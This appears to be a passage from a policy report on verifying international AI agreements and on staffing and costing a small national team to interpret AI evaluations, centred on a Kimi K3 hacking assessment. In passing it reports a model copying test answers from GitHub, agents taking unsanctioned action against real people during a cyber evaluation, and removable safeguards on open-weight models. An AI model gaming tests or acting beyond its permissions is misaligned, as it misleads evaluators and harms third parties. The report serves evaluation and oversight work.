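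Even a perfect measurement would not establish compliance if the treaty were badly worded. Developers often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations, but its chips actually perform 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, chips that performed 1.04 × 10^26 operations would have done only 6.9 × 10^25 different ones. Whether the developer had broken a limit between those two figures would depend on whether the limit counted repeated operations. A diplomat who did not know about this practice could sign a treaty that failed to specify whether repeats count.

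Most cases would be clearer than this one. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass the limit in 39 days even at 30% utilisation, so its owner could not defend itself by arguing about efficiency. But a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to stay in the range where experts disagree.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous evidence could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely, demand more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation. They assume that a leading chip costs $2 an hour, so switching off 20,000 chips would cost about $1 million a day. A government asked to support that demand would want to know whether 60% was a careful estimate or a guess.

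### Whether verification requires expertise

These examples support the view that a state needs absorptive capacity, meaning some knowledge of its own, before it can use other people's findings. Verification itself does not require every state to have this capacity. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms-control agreements, and the agreements constrained both sides even though most countries had no part in the process.

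Technology might also reduce how much each government has to understand. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer's computers would first produce a cryptographic commitment to the data, similar to the hashes Anthropic published for unpatched software flaws. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the centre, where a program would check that the data matched the commitment and run tests on them. Nobody could read the data, and the centre would release only the test results.

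A government could understand a verdict of "compliant" without knowing anything about utilisation. But it would have to trust the program, the chips it ran on and the people who guarded the building. Harack and colleagues hope that competent parties would examine one another's code and equipment. That would reassure a state only if it were one of those parties or trusted one of them. Strict secrecy also leaves less evidence for anyone else to check. A state would therefore still need expertise, but mostly while the parties were designing the system and whenever they changed it. This is much easier to arrange than having an expert ready for every dispute.

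A more basic objection is that states without labs or large numbers of chips do not need to verify anything. Belfield thinks governance could focus on five to ten companies, and Scher and Thiergart note that an agreement needs fewer members if fewer countries have the chips. Baker and colleagues add that a third country could rely on American intelligence to catch Chinese violations and on Chinese intelligence to catch American ones, since each rival would want to expose the other.

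This is a good argument for letting the great powers collect most of the evidence. But it assumes that the two rivals will be honest about each other, and each would have a motive to exaggerate. If the United States announced that a Chinese training run had exceeded the limit, and China replied that the Americans had overestimated chip utilisation, a third country without experts could do little except side with its ally. The two might also agree to ignore each other's violations without any other country knowing.

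Other countries also have practical roles in enforcement. Baker and colleagues want every state that hosts large-scale AI computing to take part, because a state that stayed out could rent its chips to a country that was breaking the rules. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, might have to stop exports to a violator at great cost to its own industry, and would presumably want to examine the evidence first.

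Members of a treaty body often vote on compliance whether or not they have the technology in question. In April 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights after investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. Most of the countries that voted had no chemical weapons, but their votes decided the result. If an AI treaty worked in the same way, a dispute over whether utilisation was 30% or 60% could end in a vote by governments that had never trained a large model.

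Countries cast such votes according to alliances as well as evidence, and expertise would not change that. But it would make it harder for an ally to win a country's vote with a bad calculation. Chatham House warns that enforcement becomes impossible when compliance is continually contested. If more governments could recognise a weak technical argument, at least some of those disputes should be shorter.

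A state without experts can join a useful AI agreement and may be safer as a result, but it cannot tell whether an accusation of noncompliance is sound.

### Breaches caused by a lack of capacity

A state suspected of breaking the agreement might itself lack the capacity to comply. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They traced many breaches to vague treaty language, governments' limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. They therefore doubted that sanctions were the right response to most breaches.

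Suppose a treaty requires a government to report where its country's AI chips are. The country's largest cloud company owns 6,000, but the ministry reports only 4,000 because it has no register, no staff who can tell one kind of chip from another and no legal power to enter the company's buildings. To an inspector, the missing 2,000 look like smuggling or a secret project, but the ministry may have miscounted. Sanctions would not help it count accurately, but a few months of help from another country's regulator might.

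The training example also contains the other two problems an inspector could mistake for cheating. A treaty that does not say whether repeated operations count is vague in the way Chayes and Chayes described. A developer with weak engineers may run its chips at 30% utilisation when the inspectors assume 60%, and so be unable to account for half of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors could help such a developer become more efficient. This would resolve the ambiguity but also give a competitor valuable knowledge, so the countries with the best engineers might refuse.

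Chayes and Chayes's optimism about states' intentions is harder to apply to frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart design their checks for governments that might spend billions of dollars on evading them, because the advantage from secretly building a stronger model could be enormous. Offering help to such a government would only give it more time to evade the checks. A country with 6,000 chips can much more plausibly blame noncompliance on a lack of capacity than the United States or China can, because those two have enough staff to count their chips.

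Governments seem aware that they are short of capacity. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The two priorities overlap in verification, because a government must be able to keep a register of chips to show that it is following a safety rule about them.

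### Three ways to reach a judgement

An agreement could leave each state to judge the evidence for itself, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does. Governments could then use intelligence that they would never share, but each would need its own experts. In practice, a handful of governments would assess the evidence themselves and the rest would adopt one of their conclusions.

Alternatively, a central inspectorate could judge compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that international institutions often do this for other agreements. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would check countries' own systems of AI regulation, and countries that fell short could not import the most advanced chips, much as in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues based on aviation audits. The agency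 would give small states access to a shared team of specialists, and a country under inspection might trust the agency's inspectors more than a rival's.

Baker and colleagues expect a third-party inspectorate to take longer to set up than direct checks between two states. It would have no intelligence service of its own, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national governments. An AI inspectorate would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts that the European AI Office and the British institute already compete for. If a member disputed its estimate of utilisation, the other members would still have to decide whether to believe the inspectors.

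States could also pool their experts. Ten countries might each contribute two or three people to a shared team that reads the inspectors' data, repeats the important calculations and explains to all ten governments what remains uncertain. This would cost less than ten national teams and give members a second opinion on the central inspectorate's findings. The network of AI safety institutes has shown that officials from several countries can find errors in one another's tests, though it has never had to judge whether a member broke a promise.

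The United States and China could end up in separate pools of experts. The United States and many of its allies belong to the network of institutes, and China does not. In July a Chinese research academy launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities. If the two groups never worked together, their experts could issue reports with opposite conclusions about a disputed training run. The group of seismologists that prepared for the test ban reduced this risk by including both American and Soviet scientists from the start.

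The most promising arrangement is probably a combination in which an inspectorate collects the evidence, a pool of reviewers from both camps and from neutral countries examines it, and governments decide what to do. The inspectorate would save small states the expense of gathering data, and the pool would make it harder for a great power to dismiss an unwelcome finding as a rival's invention. Governments are unlikely to give up the final decision.

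States without frontier labs could contribute inspectors, as well as votes, to a shared verification effort. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, since the people under inspection might suspect a rival's officials of looking for trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of neutral inspectors who would live at a data centre and have only limited contact with home. A country that can't afford to train a frontier model could still supply these inspectors and interviewers, but it would need to train them before the first dispute began.

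## The smallest national team that could interpret and act on AI evaluations

Anyone who might have to judge a dispute under an AI agreement first needs to be able to read an ordinary evaluation. The assessment of Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is good practice because it is short, public and easy to misread. The British institute and the American testing center published it jointly on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

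They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for partial progress towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June, scored 24%. The second was the 32-step simulated company network that the British institute had also used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

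Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. A minister who read only the headline might decide that Kimi K3 was nothing to worry about.

### How much ten attempts prove

Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be quite different from the observed ones. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with each result.

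| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| A leading closed model, same attack | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Another leading closed model, same attack | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Kimi K3, running code of its choice through a V8 flaw | 0 of 41 | 0–9% |

Overlapping intervals, such as those for one and six successes, are not enough to conclude that two models could be equally good, though beginners often make this mistake. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as one against six would occur only about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2%. The closed models also got much further on average and averaged 20 successes on the 41 V8 flaws, where Kimi K3 had none. UK AISI / CAISI therefore had good reason to place Kimi K3 well below the leaders, but ten attempts are too few to show how far below.

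Kimi K3 may sometimes succeed at the task even though it failed all 41 attempts, because a model that succeeded 9% of the time would still occasionally fail 41 times in a row. The 9% figure also assumes that the 41 flaws are typical of those an attacker would meet, but all of them are in one very well-defended piece of software. Other systems, such as a hospital's old booking system, might be much easier to break into.

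A model's name can also mislead, because versions with the same name may differ in capability. The British institute, AISI, found that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version in its April report. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer version also solved the second simulation, so it was probably better.

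### What the result means for a defender

An attacker can try more than once. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate that a full attempt at a simulated company attack costs about £65 with the best public model of early 2026. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about £1,400. If the true rate is near the bottom of the interval, the attacker would need hundreds of attempts, and defenders of a real network might notice the first few. But if the network is poorly defended, a success rate of 10% rather than 60% would mostly just raise the attacker's costs.

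The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and the comparison also changes when those safeguards are back on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network, and anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

A third trap is the combined score that UK AISI and CAISI calculated to compare models over time. On their scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance would rise to 91%. Kimi K3's score comes entirely from ExploitBench, a test of V8 exploits, whereas the other models' scores also reflect other kinds of hacking test. An official who quoted Kimi K3's score as a measure of general hacking ability would therefore be overstating what was tested.

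To get from this assessment to a decision, somebody has to ask at least seven questions.

| Question | Answer for Kimi K3 | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test? | The one available before the weights were due for release | Knowledge of how developers release and update models |
| How many attempts did they make? | Ten on the network, and 41 browser tasks | Statistics |
| How hard did they try? | Up to 100 million tokens per network attempt, on a small selection of tests | Experience of running evaluations |
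| Were the safeguards on? | Off for the American models; Kimi K3's did not stop it | Understanding of how a model differs from a product |
| Does the test resemble our networks? | It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way through | Network security |
| Who here could use this ability? | Anyone who can pay for access or rent enough chips | Knowledge of local crime and computing |
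| What can we do about it? | Warn organisations and repair systems, but not recall the weights | Law and public administration |

The last three questions are about the country as much as the model, so no foreign institute can answer them properly. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that known AI-enabled attacks have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, so a government that read the Kimi K3 assessment well would probably give its hospitals a deadline to fix those.

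### Six jobs for a small team

The team's first job is to read evaluations. When a developer releases an important model, the team should be able to tell ministers within a few days what the testers did, what the results mean for the country, and how sure the team is of its conclusions. If the results have no implications for the country, the team needs to say so.

Second, it should rerun some public tests, mainly because people who have run a test know how it can go wrong. In August 2026 the American security firm Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 in the British institute's public hacking environment. The test computer could reach GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model downloaded the answers from there. Frontier Security blamed weak safeguards in the model, while the institute blamed the firm's test setup, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). A small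 team could make the same mistake and report a very high score.

Hacking tests could also do damage. AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. If that can happen at a specialist institute, a ministry should not run such tests on its office network. The team would need separate machines, accounts that have very limited permissions and that it can cancel immediately, and enough monitoring to see what the model is doing.

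The third job is testing in local languages. The joint exercises showed that even a country with little computing power can do this. For the East African telecoms regulator, it would mean writing a few hundred realistic mobile-money scams and paying fluent speakers to mark the model's answers.

Fourth, the team must be able to receive confidential results. Other governments will not share details of a working jailbreak with an office that keeps its files in ordinary email. Not everyone on the team needs a security clearance. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people can develop many tests of biological risk without seeing classified information. Two cleared people and a secure room would be enough to start with.

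Handling incidents is the job a small team is most likely to underestimate. Staffing a single desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 33 of them after holidays and sick leave. A team of six that did this would have almost nobody left for other work. It should instead train the night staff of the national cybersecurity agency to recognise an AI incident, and keep one of its own people on call.

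Finally, the team has to advise whoever can act. In the imagined East African country, a good analysis would just join the file that three offices were passing around. The government has to decide in advance who receives the team's warnings and how soon the recipients must reply. The team does not need legal powers of its own, and there is a case for giving those powers to a separate body, since analysts who also have to defend a ban in court may become reluctant to change their minds.

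### What existing institutes spend

Published budgets are a poor guide to what these jobs cost, because governments count different things.

| Country | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 | The AI Security Institute |
| Canada | C$50 million | A pledge made in 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | The commitment to a national institute |
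| Singapore | S$10 million a year | The institute, in addition to a larger grant of 2022 |
| India | ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees) | The "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the national AI programme |
| South Korea | ₩10.1 trillion | All national AI spending in the 2026 budget |

The British figures come from the science ministry, DSIT (2025), and predate the extra £120 million for the institute announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Australian figure comes from a personal blog, hey.paris, and the Canadian, Singaporean, Indian and South Korean ones come from a personal website, veda.ng, so these five figures deserve less confidence.

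South Korea's figure covers all government spending on AI, so it doesn't show how much goes to its institute. India's figure, which is 0.2% of the national AI budget, covers a programme that funds both its institute and other work. Japan's institute is part of a larger government agency, so its cost is hard to separate out.

Staff figures are even scarcer. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit. Governments can announce an institute much faster than they can staff one. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* left Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea out of its comparison of the network's early members because they had not yet announced much detail.

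### The cost of three teams

A better way to estimate the cost is to list the roles the team needs. A team of six could consist of a head who advises ministers, two engineers who run evaluations, a network security specialist, someone to lead the language tests, and a lawyer who also manages incidents and confidential files. It needs two engineers so that one can check the other's work. At least one of the six should know statistics well.

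A team of 15 would have two or three people for most jobs, so it could keep working if someone resigned. It could also maintain a few tests of its own. A team of 40 could test several kinds of risk at once and deal with developers directly, much as the EU's safety unit does.

Staff are the largest expense. *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a job advertisement from Britain's AISI, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, with a midpoint of £105,000. AISI adds a pension contribution of 28.97%, or about £30,000 at the midpoint. Assuming another 15% for payroll taxes and £25,000 for an office, travel and training, each person costs about £176,000 a year.

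The estimate for language tests assumes that two people each spend four minutes marking each of 3,000 answers. That takes 400 hours, which costs £10,000 at £25 an hour. The estimate for chips assumes the team rents 64 of them, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, at $2 per chip per hour and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Yearly cost, in thousands of pounds | Assumption | 6 people | 15 people | 40 people |
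|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £176,000 each | 1,056 | 2,640 | 7,040 |
| Paid access to closed models | 20, 60 or 200 evaluations at £5,000 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Rented chips | 2, 8 or 52 weeks | 33 | 132 | 860 |
| Language tests | 4, 12 or 30 tests at £10,000 | 40 | 120 | 300 |
| Secure room and computers | A rough guess | 150 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Outside experts | 100, 300 or 1,000 days at £1,000 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
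| Contingency | 20% of the above | 296 | 778 | 2,340 |
| **Total** | | **1,775** | **4,670** | **14,040** |

The smallest team would therefore cost about £1.8 million a year, and the largest about £14 million. Salaries affect the cost far more than computing does. If a country could hire equally good people at half the British salary, the team of six would cost about £1.2 million. If it recruited abroad, like the Emirati nuclear regulator, it might have to pay everyone the top British salary, which would bring the cost to about £2.2 million.

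These figures could well be too low. They leave out the cost of setting up the team, and the British institute's £66 million comes to as much as £660,000 per technical employee, about twice the cost per head here. Much of the difference is presumably spent on research, support staff and computing that a small team would not need. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of tens of millions of dollars a year is also higher, but it includes training people across the country to run and adapt models.

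The tests can be cheap. At £65 an attempt, a hundred attempts at a simulated network attack would cost £6,500. If a model succeeded in ten of them, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 5% to 18%, compared with 0% to 45% for one success in ten attempts. A team that could run Kimi K3 might have made the most uncertain estimate in the British and American assessment more precise for less than one employee costs per month. The newest closed models are likely to cost more per attempt, and a team would still have to set up the test correctly.

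A national team that can interpret and act on AI evaluations probably needs at least six people, and six would be enough only if a cybersecurity agency could lend them its night staff and secure rooms. A country without such an agency would need closer to 15. Neither team could test whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, because that requires rare specialists and sometimes secret information.

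### Pooling, contractors and secondments

Neighbouring countries could share a team. If five of them split the cost of 15 people, each would pay about £930,000. Regional aviation bodies have not removed the need for national staff, so each country would also need perhaps two people at home to deal with the shared team and explain its findings to ministers. With the same 20% contingency, those two would cost about £420,000, bringing each country's total to nearly £1.4 million.

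This saves the country only about a quarter compared with having six people of its own, but gives it access to 15 specialists. The drawbacks are mostly political. Five governments would have to agree on which languages and risks to test first, and a developer or an ally willing to show confidential results to one of them might not trust the other four.

Hiring outside evaluators is quicker than building a team. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop an evaluation: a government institute can do it alone, the institute can work with contractors, a funded independent group can do it, or the AI developer can. They favour keeping the most sensitive tests inside government, such as tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For hacking tests that need only ordinary access to a model, they would fund several outside groups.

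Outside evaluators may depend on AI developers for most of their income, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access for the evaluators, so that they rely less on contracts with the companies they judge. A small state has little to offer in such a negotiation. Thurnherr and colleagues also say that institutes in countries with frontier companies could run the most critical tests for institutes elsewhere, though Britain's experience in autumn 2026 suggests that the American government might object.

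Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a public body would notice if an evaluation did not work, and point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. A ministry that bought the test, the results and the explanation from one contractor would have no way to tell whether the evaluation worked. It would do better to hire contractors for specialist tests and keep employees who can challenge their work.

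Secondments are probably the best way to train those employees. A year at an established institute would cost about £176,000 per person on the assumptions above, and NORSAR gained a great deal from sending its analysts to foreign data centres. But the host might keep secondees away from confidential results, and might offer them permanent jobs. A government could require secondees to come home for two or three years, but it would have to give them interesting work.

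### Using AI models to read the evidence

AI models could do part of the reading. A good model can go through a long system card in minutes, translate it, list what the developer left out and search thousands of test transcripts for signs of a fault. It could also have calculated the intervals for Kimi K3. This help might let a team of six get through all of the material instead of almost none of it.

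The main danger is that the team would come to depend on the companies it is supposed to check. If it used a model to review that model's own system card, it would be relying on the developer's product to assess the developer's work. Even without deliberate bias, the model might miss the same problems as the people who trained it. The developer could also withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June 2026, and might be able to see confidential documents the team uploaded.

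Britain has accepted this kind of dependence on a large scale. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. HM Treasury's budget announcement presents the credits as a vote of confidence in Britain and also promises to reduce its dependence on other countries. The credits may well be good value, but a lab that gets so much of its computing from two companies would find it awkward to have a dispute with either.

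A small team can limit the problem by using models from at least two developers, preferably in different countries, and by running an open-weight model on its own computers for confidential work. A small model that fits on one or two chips would be enough to translate and search documents. These steps don't help if every model makes the same mistake.

People therefore have to check a sample of the work. Suppose a model reads 2,000 transcripts and the team rereads 30 at random without finding an error. By the same calculation as for Kimi K3's zero in 41, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%, or about 230 transcripts. Rereading 300 without finding an error would lower that upper limit to about 1%, but would take ten times as long. The AI judges' mistakes in the joint exercises suggest that the team should expect to do much more of the work itself in languages where the model is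 weak.

### Whether small states should simply rely on others

One objection is that a small state should spend nothing on evaluation. Britain already publishes good tests, and six people are unlikely to discover anything about Kimi K3's hacking ability that the British and Americans missed. The same £1.8 million a year could pay for hospital computer repairs, which would protect patients whether or not the next model was dangerous.

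This objection is largely right for very small states. The team of six would cost about £18 per person in a country of 100,000 people, compared with 36p in a country of five million. The smaller country would do better to employ one or two capable readers, join a regional team if one exists, and spend the rest on repairs.

Larger states should also rely on others, but not for everything. They have no reason to repeat a competent British test of how well a model hacks, but they do need someone who can notice that the test had no defenders, that the safeguards were off, or that the tested version is no longer the one on sale. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Wallich, an interviewee from the British institute speaking in a personal capacity, who argues that governments need both regulation and the ability to interpret how AI systems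 behave. As an evaluator, Wallich has an interest in making this argument, but the Kimi K3 assessment supports it. The assessment is clear and states its main limitations openly, yet an untrained reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from it in several ways.

Some expertise also helps a country spend money on repairs more effectively. It cannot fix every computer at once, so somebody has to decide whether a new model makes it more urgent to protect the power grid or the tax office.

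### The danger of false assurance

The opposite objection is that a small team is worse than none, because ministers will think the country has dealt with AI. The team might test a chatbot briefly, find no problems and give official approval to a dangerous product. Companies would quote the result in their advertising.

If the team asked a chatbot for help with 50 different frauds and it refused every time, its true failure rate could still be about 7%. At that rate, fraudsters who made 10,000 similar requests might succeed about 700 times. The team would presumably know this, but the minister who announced that the chatbot had passed might not.

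A government can reduce the danger by forbidding the team to certify models. The British institute does not certify models either. Each report should list the important risks that the team did not test, and the team's head should be free to tell a minister that the evidence does not support a judgement. Keeping the team out of a ministry whose main task is to attract AI companies would also help. A determined minister could still misuse a report, but publishing the reports would make it easier for others to object.

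A government without a team can also be falsely assured, because its officials would still receive system cards and would probably take a refusal rate of 99% at face value. A government with a team can test whether it is good enough. Once a year, an experienced institute abroad could send the team an evaluation containing several deliberate faults, such as a broken marking program, a mislabelled model version or a conclusion drawn from only ten attempts. If the team missed most of them, the minister would have good reason to get a second opinion on its next report.
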